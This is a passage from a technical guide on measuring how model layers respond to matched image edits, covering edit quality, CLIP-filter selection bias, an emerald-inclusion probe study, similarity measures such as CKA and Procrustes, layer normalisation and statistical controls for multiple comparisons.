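| Qwen-Image-Edit | 62 | 90 | 92 | 36 |
| Flux.1-Kontext-Dev | 34 | 46 | 88 | 44 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 44 | 68 | 86 | 50 |

If the Flux pairs were used to test whether a model registers age, most of them would not show the intended change in age. The classifier may account for part of the apparently severe failure of minimality in the last column. Few women in such photographs have beards, so a classifier can learn to treat a beard as evidence of gender and then misjudge a bearded woman. Melistas and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their measure, which assumes that the classifiers work correctly.

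The tester can check the mug's colour without a classifier, by reading the hue of the pixels inside the outline and asking a few people to name it.

To check that an edit is minimal, *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) automatically outlines the target object and requires enough change inside the outline and little outside it. It tolerates small distortions of the whole frame, because a one-pixel shift would otherwise look like a change everywhere. Some changes outside the outline should also be allowed. If a red mug is edited to blue but its reflection in the tabletop stays red, the image would pass a strict outline test and look wrong. *ConserveEdit* (2026) points out that replacing a lamp should also change its shadow and reflection, so its method allows limited changes in a margin around the object.

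Composition can be measured with LPIPS, which uses a neural network to approximate how different two images look and is 0 for identical images. On small photographs of faces, the best of three generators that Melistas and colleagues tested scored 0.063 after one null edit and 0.200 after ten, while the worst scored 0.290 and 0.462. In *Déjà-VAE* (2026), ten null edits with one unmodified editor also changed colours by an average of 18.7 units on the CIELAB scale, where people begin to notice a difference at around 2. The tester should therefore make every version of the mug from the original photograph rather than from another edit, and drop an editor whose null edits change the mug's colour.

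Pairs can pass these checks and still be useless. *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (2026) describes a generator of brain scans that produced much the same output for many different patients. The outputs had the requested feature and were about as far from the originals as a genuine edit would be, so neither the effectiveness score nor the distance score revealed the fault. Comparing several pairs side by side would reveal it, and trying to undo the edit should too, because the original patient's anatomy can't be recovered from a picture that has lost it.

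### Filtering with the model under test

Checking thousands of pairs by eye is slow, so many researchers use a model to discard the bad ones. This is circular when they then test the same model, or one built on it. COCO-Counterfactuals is a clear example because Le and colleagues published their thresholds and noticed the problem themselves.

They generated both images of each pair, one from the original caption and one from the rewritten caption, with an image generator set up to keep the two layouts similar. For every pair of captions they made 100 pairs of images and had CLIP choose. CLIP turns images and captions into vectors in a shared space. A pair survived if each image had a cosine of at least 0.2 with its caption and the two images had a cosine of at least 0.7 with each other. From the survivors, Le and colleagues took the pair with the highest value of

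CLIP_dir = cos(*T′* − *T*, *I′* − *I*)

where *T* and *T′* are CLIP's vectors for the two captions, and *I* and *I′* are its vectors for the two images. Of 24,508 caption pairs, 17,410 had at least one pair of images that survived.

The filter partly determines the result if these pairs are used to measure CLIP's own shift. For vectors of length 1, a cosine of at least 0.7 means a distance of at most √(2 − 1.4), or about 0.77, so no pair that passes the filter can show a larger shift at CLIP's output. The 0.2 threshold also discards pictures that CLIP fails to match with their captions, including good pictures that it fails to recognise.

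Filtering by CLIP_dir also favours pairs whose image shift points the same way as the caption shift. If CLIP's image shifts for a red-to-blue edit were pure noise in 512 dimensions, the best of 100 pairs would still have a cosine of about 0.11 with the caption shift, through selection alone. Over enough pairs selected this way, the directional consistency score that Sonthalia and colleagues used would also approach 0.11 instead of 0. That is above the lowest cosine they found for CLIP across number regimes, so this kind of filter could produce a "colour direction" of that strength from noise.

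Le and colleagues' retrieval results fit this account. They asked models to find the right caption for each picture and the right picture for each caption, then compared the scores with those on ordinary photographs. The rate at which the right caption ranked first was 51% lower for BridgeTower and 57% lower for Flava, two other vision-language models, but only 21% lower for CLIP. CLIP placed the right picture in its top five 7% more often than it did with ordinary photographs. Le and colleagues suspect that the filter contaminated CLIP's results and call CLIP unsuitable for this test. CLIP may also be better at the task, and the comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations.

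Having people check the images afterwards does not remove the selection bias, because the annotators saw only images that had passed CLIP's filter. They matched 73% of the images to the right caption, and on those images alone CLIP's top-five rate rose by 16%. Models that use CLIP as their encoder, such as LLaVA, are exposed to the same bias, most directly in the encoder's own layers.

CLIP is also poor at detecting the attributes in question. *CompoSET* (2026) tests encoders on pairs that differ by a single edit. Its group score, as usually defined, requires matching both images and both captions correctly, which guessing would achieve about 17% of the time. A small version of CLIP scored 20.4% on 618 colour edits and 1.7% on 483 material edits. So CLIP could easily approve a failed edit, such as one that was meant to recolour a red mug but left it red.

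A different model makes a better filter but may still not be enough. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) warns that some edits change a classifier's prediction by adding meaningless patterns, which can also cause errors in the other models that score the edit. Human review and direct measurements of pixel colour avoid that particular error.

### The emerald study

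*Pretraining Objective Matters in Extreme Low-Data FGVC* (Hackett, Thudumu et al., 2026) reports a small test that shows what can be concluded from matched pairs without controls. The test examined how well image encoders detect inclusions, the dark flaws inside an emerald. A certified gemologist had graded 21 of the 37 stones "eye-clean" (no visible inclusions), 9 moderately included and 7 heavily included.

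They compared four encoders with the same architecture but different training. The supervised encoder learned from labelled images, SigLIP2 from images paired with text, MAE by filling in hidden parts of images, and DINOv3 by matching the outputs of a copy of itself. They trained a linear probe on each encoder's output to predict the grade.

Then they opened the photographs of the 21 clean stones in Photoshop and painted dark deposits and grey streaks inside each stone, leaving its outline, the lighting and the background as they were. Their measure was the probe's margin,

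*m*(*x*) = *z*_clean(*x*) − max(*z*_moderate(*x*), *z*_heavy(*x*))

where each *z* is the probe's score for a grade. The margin drop is *m*(original) − *m*(edited). If a stone goes from 5 for clean and 1 for moderate, its highest other score, to 3 and 2, its margin falls from 4 to 1 and the drop is 3.

| Encoder | Mean margin drop | Standard deviation | Stones no longer graded clean |
|---|---|---|---|
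| SigLIP2 | 4.61 | 2.46 | 8 of 21 |
| Supervised | 3.13 | 2.80 | 4 of 21 |
| DINOv3 | 1.91 | 1.29 | 1 of 21 |
| MAE | 0.02 | 1.16 | 0 of 21 |

SigLIP2's drop is far too large to be explained by which stones were sampled. MAE's mean is close to zero, but individual margins moved both up and down (standard deviation 1.16). Hackett and colleagues reasonably call this inconsistent sensitivity rather than no sensitivity.

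MAE's unchanged margin is weak evidence that its encoder is insensitive to the edit. The margin measures only movement along the directions that the probe uses, so MAE's output could have shifted a long way in others. MAE's probe was also poor at grading real stones, scoring 0.636 where chance is 0.5 (p = 0.053), so the margin may have stayed the same because the probe was bad.

The study reports neither a null edit nor a nuisance edit. Its stated aim was to separate a response to inclusions from a response to global properties such as the stone's shape, the background and the overall colour. The pairs hold shape and background fixed, but painting dark deposits into a green stone makes it darker overall and changes its average colour, so the test does not rule out a response to overall colour. SigLIP2 might have responded to the darkening, or to any brushwork inside the stone.

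Overfitting in the probe is another possible explanation. Each encoder outputs 768 numbers, so a linear probe trained on only 37 stones can usually fit any set of grades exactly. Hackett and colleagues do not state whether they trained the probe in this test on the unedited versions of the same 21 stones. If they did, the original margins would be inflated and almost any edit might lower them, which a null edit would have revealed.

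The ranking of the encoders is also uncertain. The margin's units depend on the scale of each encoder's output and on how its probe was fitted, so a margin of 4.61 is not necessarily a stronger response than one of 3.13. The number of regraded stones is easier to compare, but SigLIP2 and the supervised encoder differ by only four. The study also does not report that a gemologist graded the edited pictures, so it is unclear how many of the 21 should have changed grade.

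The results support the claim that SigLIP2's output, read through this probe, changes when someone paints dark marks inside a clean emerald. Testing whether it responds to inclusions specifically would require three more versions of the same 21 photographs: one saved through the same Photoshop steps with nothing painted, one darkened evenly to the same average brightness, and one with the same marks on the backdrop beside the stone. If uniform darkening alone lowered SigLIP2's margin by 4, inclusions could explain only about 0.6 of the 4.61 drop. If it lowered the margin by 0.5, inclusions could still explain most of the drop.

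## Measuring the shift at each layer

Every measure of a shift leaves something out, as the probe's margin did in the emerald study. For the two mug photographs, the tester must choose which tokens to read, how to turn two lists of 4,096 numbers into one distance, and how to compare that distance between layers. These choices can change the shape of the shift profile even when the model and the photographs stay the same.

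### Where to read the state

The mug might cover 40 of the 576 image tokens in LLaVA-1.5. Reading those 40 is the most direct way to see how a layer represents the mug, but it misses anything the model has stored at other tokens, such as those showing the table. When the image comes before the question, the mug's tokens also can't show whether the model picks out colour because the user asked about it.

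The state of the last token before the answer may contain little information about an attribute that is irrelevant to the question. If the question is "Is there a mug?", changing the mug's colour to blue may hardly affect this state, even if it clearly changes the states of the image tokens. If the question is "What colour is the mug?", the last token's state may change a lot in the late layers simply because the model is about to output a different word.

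Averaging over all the image tokens means the tester doesn't have to choose which ones to measure, but it dilutes a local change. Suppose each of the 40 mug tokens moves by the same vector of length 1 and the rest don't move. The average moves by 40/576, or about 0.07. If 20 of the tokens moved one way and 20 the opposite way, the average wouldn't move. Measuring the shift at each token and then averaging the lengths avoids that cancellation. With speech, an average also discards the order of events. Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Heard but Not Heeded*, average each layer's states over a whole recording and acknowledge that this loses changes over time, which may matter for a style such as laughing.

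Comparing states token by token only works if each position corresponds to the same part of the input in both runs. Edits that change the number of tokens shift the positions of everything after them. If a caption's "red mug" becomes "turquoise mug", and "red" is one token but "turquoise" is three, every later word moves two places along, and "mug" is compared with a fragment of "turquoise".

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, ran into this problem with text. They ran 300 passages through GPT-2, an early language model, before and after six kinds of corruption, and compared the states at each layer. Replacing or shuffling tokens keeps the number of tokens the same, but random characters, typing errors, random words and synonyms can change it. Chan and colleagues cut every passage to 128 tokens to make the two sets of states the same size, but they point out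 that this doesn't restore the match between tokens. Random characters and typing errors produced the lowest similarity scores, and some of that may come from comparing the wrong tokens with each other. For activation patching, which needs matching positions, they used only token replacement and shuffling.

A tester can avoid most of the trouble by choosing colour words that the model splits into the same number of tokens. If that isn't possible, the tester can average over each word's tokens and compare the words instead. In models such as Qwen2-VL, the number of image tokens depends on the resolution, so the red and blue photographs should have identical dimensions.

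### Four measures

Write *h* for a layer's state with the red mug and *h′* for its state with the blue one. Three common measures compare the two directly:

Euclidean distance = ‖*h′* − *h*‖

cosine distance = 1 − *h*·*h′* / (‖*h*‖ ‖*h′*‖)

projection = (*h′* − *h*)·*v* / ‖*v*‖

The Euclidean distance between the states is the shift measured in the basic test. The cosine distance depends only on the angle between the states and ranges from 0 to 2.

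The projection measures how far the state moves along an attribute direction *v*, such as the average red-to-blue difference over many objects. If *v* is (0, −0.6, 0.8), a recolouring that moves the state by exactly that vector has a projection of 1. A change of lamp that moves it by (1, 0, 0) is just as large but has a projection of 0. The tester should estimate *v* from pairs other than the one being measured, because a pair used to estimate *v* will tend to line up with it. A low projection can also mean that *v* is wrong for this object, since many of the directions that Sonthalia and colleagues tested transferred poorly between kinds of image.

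Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two whole sets of states. Put the states for *n* red photographs in the rows of a matrix *X* and those for their blue partners in the same rows of *Y*. Subtract from each column its own mean, and then compute

CKA = ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖²_F / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖_F ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖_F)

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. A value of 1 means that the photographs relate to one another in the same way in both sets, up to a change of overall scale. CKA has no value for a single pair, since subtracting the mean of one row leaves only zeros.

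### A shift hidden by what the states share

Suppose the red mug gives the state (10, 1) and the blue mug gives (10, −1). Their dot product is 99 and each has a squared length of 101, so the cosine distance is 1 − 99/101, or about 0.02. This understates the layer's reaction if every photograph in the test set produces a first number close to 10, because that number then carries no information about the mug. Subtracting the shared (10, 0) from both states leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine distance is 2, the maximum. The Euclidean distance is 2 both before and after, because subtracting the same vector from both states doesn't change their difference.

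The tester has to compute the shared part from a large reference set of other photographs. If the tester subtracts the mean of just the two mug states, the results are always opposite vectors, so their cosine distance is 2 whenever the two states differ at all.

Real language models have such components. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that a few "rogue" dimensions, often only one to three, dominate standard similarity measures in models such as BERT and GPT-2. These often weren't the ones that mattered to the models' behaviour. Such dimensions can also distort Euclidean distance, because one that varies very widely can outweigh thousands of others.

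Simple corrections such as standardisation dealt with the rogue dimensions in their tests. Standardisation subtracts each dimension's mean over the reference set and divides by its standard deviation. This also magnifies dimensions that hardly vary, so a layer with many nearly constant dimensions may look noisier. Chan and colleagues instead removed the five dimensions with the highest variance before computing CKA. If the response to colour lay mostly in one of those five, this would remove most of the response too, so it's worth reporting the profile with and without the correction.

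### How CKA can miss a perfect colour code

If the red versions of three objects give the states (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1), and the blue versions give (0, 5), (1, 5) and (2, 6), then recolouring adds (0, 5) to every state. A probe that checks whether the second number is above 3 separates red from blue without error. But the column means also rise by (0, 5), so the red and blue matrices are identical after centring, and CKA is exactly 1.

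*Contravariance Theory* (2026) notes that CKA removes translations of the whole set of states and keeps the geometry within the set. That makes sense when comparing two networks, where the location of the whole set may be arbitrary. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, advise choosing a measure that ignores only differences irrelevant to the comparison. In a test of colour, a constant offset matters a great deal. If a layer moves every object by the same vector, its directional consistency is 1, yet CKA detects no change. Koduru and colleagues found a milder case in the speech model Whisper, where CKA between speaking styles stayed at 0.92 or above while probes identified the style with up to about 83% accuracy.

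CKA can also fall when little important has changed. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes how Davari and colleagues moved part of a set of states and found that CKA dropped, even though a linear classifier could still separate the classes. A low score therefore doesn't show that a layer has lost or scrambled the attribute.

CKA also tends to be higher when there are fewer pairs. If *X* and *Y* contained only independent random numbers, with *d* numbers in each state and *n* pairs, CKA would be roughly *d*/(*d* + *n*). For states of 4,096 numbers, that is about 0.98 with 100 pairs and 0.29 with 10,000. Real states vary in far fewer independent directions, so the effect is usually weaker, but a high score from a small test set may still mean very little. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that most versions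 of CKA stabilized at ten images for each of 1,000 classes, far more than most sets of matched pairs contain. A quick check is to shuffle the rows of *Y*, so that each red photograph has the wrong blue partner, and see how far the score falls.

### Comparing one layer with another

Raw shifts aren't comparable across layers. State vectors often grow longer in later layers, and a shift can grow with them without becoming more prominent. Suppose recolouring the mug moves the state by 1 at layer 5 and by 3 at layer 25, while the states for photographs of unrelated scenes are on average 10 apart at layer 5 and 60 apart at layer 25. The raw shift triples, but it falls from 10% to 5% of the average distance between unrelated scenes.

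Cosine distance is unaffected by the states' lengths, but it depends on how widely their directions vary. In an anisotropic layer, the states for all inputs fall within a narrow range of directions. A cosine distance of 0.02 is half the usual distance between unrelated pictures in a layer where they are 0.04 apart, but only a fortieth of it in a layer where they are 0.8 apart.

Both problems call for a yardstick from the same layer:

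normalised shift at layer *l* = ‖*h_l*(blue) − *h_l*(red)‖ / mean of ‖*h_l*(*x*) − *h_l*(*y*)‖

The mean in the denominator is over pairs of unrelated photographs *x* and *y*, and the tester should use the same pairs at every layer. The tester should divide both the attribute shift and the nuisance shift by each layer's mean before plotting their difference, the excess shift, against depth. This doesn't change the ratio of the two shifts within a layer, because the mean cancels.

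Normalising introduces its own ambiguity. If late layers push kitchens and streets further apart, the normalised response to colour falls even if the raw response is unchanged. Plotting the denominator alongside the profile shows whether the response or the denominator has changed.

### Testing a probe on changed questions

A tester can also measure the effect of a change by training a probe under one condition and applying it, without retraining, under another. If the probe stays accurate, the layer still represents the attribute in a form that the probe can read. For the mugs, the tester could train the probe on daylight photographs and test it on lamplit ones, or train it with one question and test it with a reworded one.

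Yu and Lee used this approach to infer what different layers of a vision-language model do. They trained their dog-breed probes on the last token's state while the model answered "Does this image show an animal? The answer must be always yes or no." Then they changed the question in three ways. The lexical variants changed the wording, for example by replacing "image" with "picture". The variant they call semantic negation replaced "animal" with an unrelated noun such as "plane", which made "no" the right answer. The format variant asked for 1 or 0 instead of yes or no. They kept only images for which the model gave the expected answer to both the original and the changed question.

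In LLaVA-1.5, accuracy in the first four layers hardly depended on the wording. Both the lexical and the semantic changes then lowered it sharply in the middle layers. From around layer 14, accuracy recovered for the lexical variants, where the answer was still "yes", but stayed low when the answer had become "no". That could reflect either a different judgement or just a different word to output, and the format variant was meant to separate the two. Its accuracy rose between layers 12 and 15 and then fell again. Yu and Lee suggest that the model has reached its decision by then and goes on to prepare the particular token. They interpret the results as four stages:

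| Inferred stage | Main evidence | LLaVA-1.5 layers | Qwen2-VL layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual grounding | Wording has little effect | 1–4 | 1 |
| Lexical integration | Small changes of wording lower accuracy | 5–11 | 2–10 |
| Semantic reasoning | Accuracy rises under a changed answer format | 12–15 | 10–20 |
| Answer formatting | Accuracy depends on the form of the answer | 16–32 | 21–28 |

LLaVA-Next showed much the same pattern as LLaVA-1.5, even though it uses about four times as many image tokens and its language model, while similar in architecture, was trained on different data. Yu and Lee conclude that the architecture of the language model determines how many layers each stage takes up. This is a reasonable guess but not a firm result, because they tested only three models, all with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and Qwen2-VL also differs from the other two in its training data and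 how it treats images.

The boundaries between stages are approximate. Elsewhere, Yu and Lee extend the second stage to layer 13, so it overlaps with the third. The measurements also don't fully support the stage names. The probes classify the dog's breed, but the model doesn't need the breed to decide whether the picture shows an animal. A rise in breed accuracy at layers 12 to 15 shows that the states under the two answer formats have become more alike in the directions the probe uses. Reasoning about the question is one possible cause.

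A transferred probe can also lose accuracy when the layer still holds the information. Each breed's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the state. If a new wording adds the same vector to every state, CKA is unaffected, but some breeds' scores rise and others fall. The probe can then make mistakes even though the dogs are as easy to tell apart as before. To distinguish such an offset from lost information, the tester can subtract each wording's mean state before applying the probe, and can also train a fresh probe on the new wording. If the fresh probe does well where the old one failed, the layer has kept the information but represents it differently.

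### How the measures perform in benchmarks

Researchers have tested similarity measures mostly by comparing different networks on the same inputs. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) proposed that a good measure should be sensitive to changes that affect what a network can do and insensitive to other changes. They compared CKA with orthogonal Procrustes distance and PWCCA (projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis). Orthogonal Procrustes distance rotates one set of states to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. PWCCA finds the directions in which the two sets correlate most strongly.

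To test the measures' sensitivity, Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, starting with the smallest. Principal components are the independent directions in which the states vary, ranked by variance. They counted the change as detected once a measure scored it as larger than the difference between two networks trained from different random starting points. CKA didn't detect the change until 97% of the components were gone, when a probe's accuracy at judging whether a film review was positive had already fallen from 80% to 63% (guessing gives 50%). Procrustes detected it at about 85%, with accuracy at 70%, and PWCCA at about 55%, with accuracy at 75%.

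CKA is so insensitive here because it uses squared quantities, which lets the largest components dominate. Suppose a layer's states have a strength of 10 in one direction and 1 in another. Deleting the weaker direction lowers CKA only from 1 to 0.99995, even if that direction was the only one that encoded the mug's colour.

PWCCA had the opposite fault. It rated layer 7 of one BERT model as further from layer 7 of a second, differently initialised model than from any other layer of its own network. Ding and colleagues then checked more systematically whether each measure gives larger distances when networks differ more in accuracy. The table shows some of the rank correlations for language models, where 1 would be perfect agreement:

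| What varied | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point and layer depth | Film reviews | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Starting point and deleted components | Film reviews | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning run | Sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning runs | Antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning runs | Numerical reasoning | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

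Procrustes was the most consistent, but no measure did well in the last two rows. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) later introduced a much larger benchmark with 24 measures, 14 architectures and six tests. One test checks whether a measure can separate networks that learned to rely on a planted shortcut from networks that did not. No measure was best overall. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision models and eleventh for models that process graphs. The best measure for vision models was Jaccard similarity, a little-used measure of how far each input keeps the same nearest neighbours.

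Rankings also varied between tests within a field. In the example results for BERT, CKA scored 0.38 on the shortcut test and Jaccard similarity scored 0.64, even though CKA ranked first for language overall. Preprocessing also had a large effect. The benchmark's two versions of Procrustes differ only in whether they first scale each set of states to the same overall size. On one graph task, the correlation between distance and difference in output was 0.63 with scaling and −0.18 without it. Differences in the size of the states evidently help some comparisons and hinder others.

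These benchmarks are only indirect evidence about matched pairs. Both compare different networks, whereas the mug test compares two inputs to one network. ReSi also uses each network's last hidden layer and covers no multimodal models. Within one network the states already share the same coordinates, so the Procrustes rotation is unnecessary and could remove part of a real response. Euclidean distance, normalised at each layer, is the more natural choice, with a projection added when the tester has a trustworthy attribute direction.

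Testers can also benchmark their own measure by adding the same vector, of known length, to the state for each red photograph and checking that the measure returns that length. They can then repeat this with a different vector for each photograph to see whether the measure can tell a consistent shift from a scattered one.

### Why a larger shift need not matter more

Even a perfectly measured shift doesn't show how important an attribute is to the model. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two unrelated features of a list of 32 ones and zeros. The easy feature was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The networks learned both perfectly and reported each through its own output, so the two features played equivalent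 roles in the task.

In the layer just before the outputs, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%, according to a later paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025). For features that are on half the time, variance grows with the square of the distance between the average "on" state and the average "off" state. A tenfold difference in variance therefore means that switching the easy feature moves the average state about 3.2 times as far as switching the hard one. Judging by the shift would wrongly suggest that the easy feature was much more important to the network.

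Part of the gap comes from the order in which the networks learn the features. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but didn't close. There are also more ways to compute a hard feature, so its effect on the state spreads over more directions. Features that were rarer in the training data also accounted for less of the variance, although the networks got them right every time.

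A larger shift for colour than for shape may reflect the model's architecture or training task. Lampinen and colleagues trained image networks to name an object's colour, texture and shape. Colour dominated the internal states of convolutional networks without residual connections (links that carry a layer's input past it and add it to its output). In ResNets, which have these connections, shape dominated, even though colour was still the easiest feature for them to learn. When the images contained three objects and the networks also had to compare two of them, both types favoured colour and texture over shape.

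Comparing the shifts caused by two attributes, or by an attribute and a nuisance factor, doesn't reliably show which one the model needs more. A vision-language model might shift a lot when the lighting changes and only a little when "left" and "right" are swapped, yet still need the left-right distinction to answer the question. Comparisons between models have the same problem. In *Representation biases*, a network trained on both an easy and a hard feature had representations very similar to those of a network trained on the easy feature alone, and very different from those of one trained only on the hard feature.

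Lampinen and colleagues also changed the states directly by adding or subtracting the average difference between states with and without a feature. This reversed the network's answers about that feature for every input and did not change its answers about the other feature. The hard feature accounted for much less of the variance, and reversing the answers about it took a smaller change to the states.

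## Separating a response to the attribute from noise

If the tester runs a model twice on the same photograph of the red mug, every layer produces the same state both times, apart from rounding error, so repeating the measurement doesn't show how uncertain it is. The uncertainty comes from nuisance factors that change along with the colour, traces left by the editing tool, and the choice of objects and scenes, since a different set of photographs would have given a different average shift.

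### What to compare the shift with

The null distribution is the range of results to expect if the layer has no special response to the attribute. The tester should build it from null edits and from nuisance edits about as large as the attribute edit. Any visible edit moves the layer's state a little, so every layer would pass a test that only compared the shift with zero. If the tester makes 19 nuisance edits of one photograph and the layer responds no differently to a colour edit, the colour edit has a one in 20 chance of producing the largest of the 20 shifts.

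*Phonological Perception of Sign Language Models* (2026) uses differences between signers as its baseline for noise. It measures how similar the states in a model's second-to-last layer are for pairs of signs that differ minimally, and for pairs of videos of the same sign by different people. Two people never make a sign in exactly the same way, so the second comparison shows how much the states vary when the sign stays the same. The model counts as sensitive only if its states for two different signs are significantly less similar than its states for two videos of the same sign.

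The result can depend on the choice of null. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* found that changes of meaning altered the late layers more than a superficial control edit did, but that meaning-preserving rewrites sometimes had more effect than changes of meaning. A tester who had run only the superficial control would have reported a response to meaning.

Shuffled labels give a much weaker null. *To See or To Please* (2026) addresses the worry that a probe could separate any two groups of inputs in a vision-language model. It randomly split 1,000 states from ordinary inputs into two groups and trained a probe at every layer of three models to tell the groups apart. No probe got above 53%, while probes that separated ordinary inputs from "blind" or noise inputs reached at least 99%. This rules out overfitting but doesn't fully address the worry, because the random groups did not differ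 in any systematic way. A split between bright and dark photographs would have been a better test.

### An invented example with 100 photographs

The numbers in this example are invented. A tester has photographs of 100 different objects, makes one colour edit and one nuisance edit of each, and measures the normalised shifts in a model with 32 layers. For each photograph, the tester subtracts the nuisance shift from the colour shift. The mean of the 100 differences at a layer is its excess shift, and their standard deviation gives two further numbers:

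standardised effect = excess shift / standard deviation of the differences

95% interval = excess shift ± 1.98 × standard deviation / √100

| Layer | Colour shift | Nuisance shift | Standard deviation | Excess shift | Ratio | Standardised effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.060 | 0.040 | −0.010 | 0.83 | −0.25 | −0.018 to −0.002 |
| 16 | 0.080 | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.060 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.054 to 0.066 |
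| 30 | 0.200 | 0.180 | 0.100 | 0.020 | 1.11 | 0.20 | 0.0002 to 0.0398 |

The colour shift is largest at layer 30, where it is two and a half times as large as at layer 16. But the nuisance edit moves layer 30 almost as far as the colour edit does. Layer 16 is the most selective by excess, ratio and standardised effect.

A layer's response to some photographs may shift a lot after any edit, and subtracting within each photograph removes much of that variation. The standardised effect is worth reporting alongside the interval because it doesn't depend on the number of photographs. With 10,000 photographs, the interval at layer 30 would shrink to about 0.018 to 0.022, clearly above zero, but the standardised effect would still be only 0.20.

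### Testing 32 layers and picking the best

The interval at layer 30 barely excludes zero (p = 0.048), and the tester has run 32 such tests. If no layer had an excess response and the layers were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95³², or 81%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests and so requires p < 0.0016 here. Layer 30 fails, with a corrected interval of −0.013 to 0.053. Layer 4's negative excess (p = 0.014) fails too. Layer 16 passes easily, with a corrected interval of 0.050 to 0.070.

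*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Without a correction for multiple comparisons, a standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The paper reports a similar result from BERT with random weights. It tests whether the principal components of each layer correlate with whether a film review is positive, and some of the correlations reach p < 0.05. According to the paper, they probably wouldn't survive a correction.

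Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when neighbouring layers give similar results, as they usually do. A sign-permutation test takes this similarity into account. For each photograph, the tester flips a coin to decide whether to swap the labels "colour" and "nuisance", using the same swap at all 32 layers. The tester then divides each layer's excess by its standard error and records the largest value across the layers, ignoring sign. After a few thousand rounds, a layer passes if its value with the original labels exceeds 95% of these maxima. *Improved cross-validated distances for multivariate pattern analysis* (Caplette and Lippé, 2026) uses a sign-permutation test with a correction for multiple tests on recordings of brain activity.

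Choosing the peak layer and then testing it on the same photographs is a less obvious form of this problem. With 32 independent layers and no real response, the highest excess would average about 2.1 standard errors above zero. Layer 30's excess is 2.0 standard errors, so a tester who reports the best layer could easily get a similar result from noise.

The best score expected by chance rises with the number of candidates searched. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) searched for the single dimension of a language model's state that best separates the words for a concept from the rest of the vocabulary. A dimension chosen in advance would score about 0.5 by chance. When they repeated the search for random sets of 50 words, the best dimension reached 0.63 to 0.65 at the 95th percentile. Their real concepts averaged 0.85 to 0.88, so the finding holds, but by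 a smaller margin than a comparison with 0.5 would suggest.

The remedy is to choose the layer on half of the photographs and test it on the other half. For layer 16, this widens the interval only from ±0.006 to about ±0.009. The tester can also choose the layer in advance. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) specified a layer at 75% of each language model's depth, tested it with 5,000 permutations, and used four other depths only to check the result. The pattern depended on the model and the depth, which would have been easy to miss if the study had reported only the best layer.

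Even a real peak is rarely confined to a single layer. In *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 49 sets of states from Gemma-4-12B, which processes sound without a separate encoder. Along with each peak, they report the earliest layer whose score is within one standard error of it and the unbroken range of layers that score at least 95% as high. They also use the same examples and the same training and test splits at every layer, so differences between layers can't come from differences in the sample.

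### ABX discrimination

If the differences in the invented example follow a bell curve, the colour edit moves the state further than the nuisance edit in about 98% of photographs at layer 16, 58% at layer 30 and 40% at layer 4. Speech researchers use a similar score, called ABX. Items A and X share the attribute and item B doesn't, and the layer succeeds if X is closer to A than to B. Poli, Chemla and Dupoux (2025), in *fastabx*, define the score for a set of triples as

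*D* = (triples with *d*(A, X) < *d*(B, X) + ½ × ties) / all triples

Here *d* is any distance between states. Chance is 0.5, and many papers report the error rate, 1 − *D*.

The tester also has to decide how to set the nuisance factors in A, B and X. To test colour "across" lighting, in Poli and colleagues' terms, the tester gives A and B the same lighting and X different lighting. For example, A could be the red mug in daylight, B the blue mug in daylight and X the red mug in lamplight. If a layer codes colour and lighting separately, each with strength 1, then X is at distance 1 from A, because only the lighting differs, and √2 from B, because both colour and lighting differ. X is always closer to A, so the layer succeeds every time, although its excess shift is 0.

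A layer that encodes only whether the mug's tint matches the light's also has an excess shift of 0, but it fails ABX every time. The red mug in lamplight and the blue mug in daylight each match their light, so the layer's states for X and B are identical. ABX distinguishes these two layers because it uses the distance between those two photographs, which differ in both factors.

ABX depends only on which of two distances is shorter. *A phonetic model of non-native spoken word processing* (2021) points out that this makes it insensitive to absolute distances, so testers can compare layers without normalising them first. But a colour shift 1% larger than the nuisance shift in every photograph gets the same perfect score as one ten times as large as the nuisance shift, so it is best to report ABX next to the excess shift.

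Poli and colleagues gave every layer of two speech models, HuBERT and WavLM, one ABX score for telling speech sounds apart with the speaker held fixed and another for telling speakers apart with the sound held fixed. They scored the layers again after fine-tuning with Spin, which trains the last two layers to be less sensitive to the speaker. The models became worse at telling speakers apart, as intended, which is good evidence that ABX measures what it is meant to.

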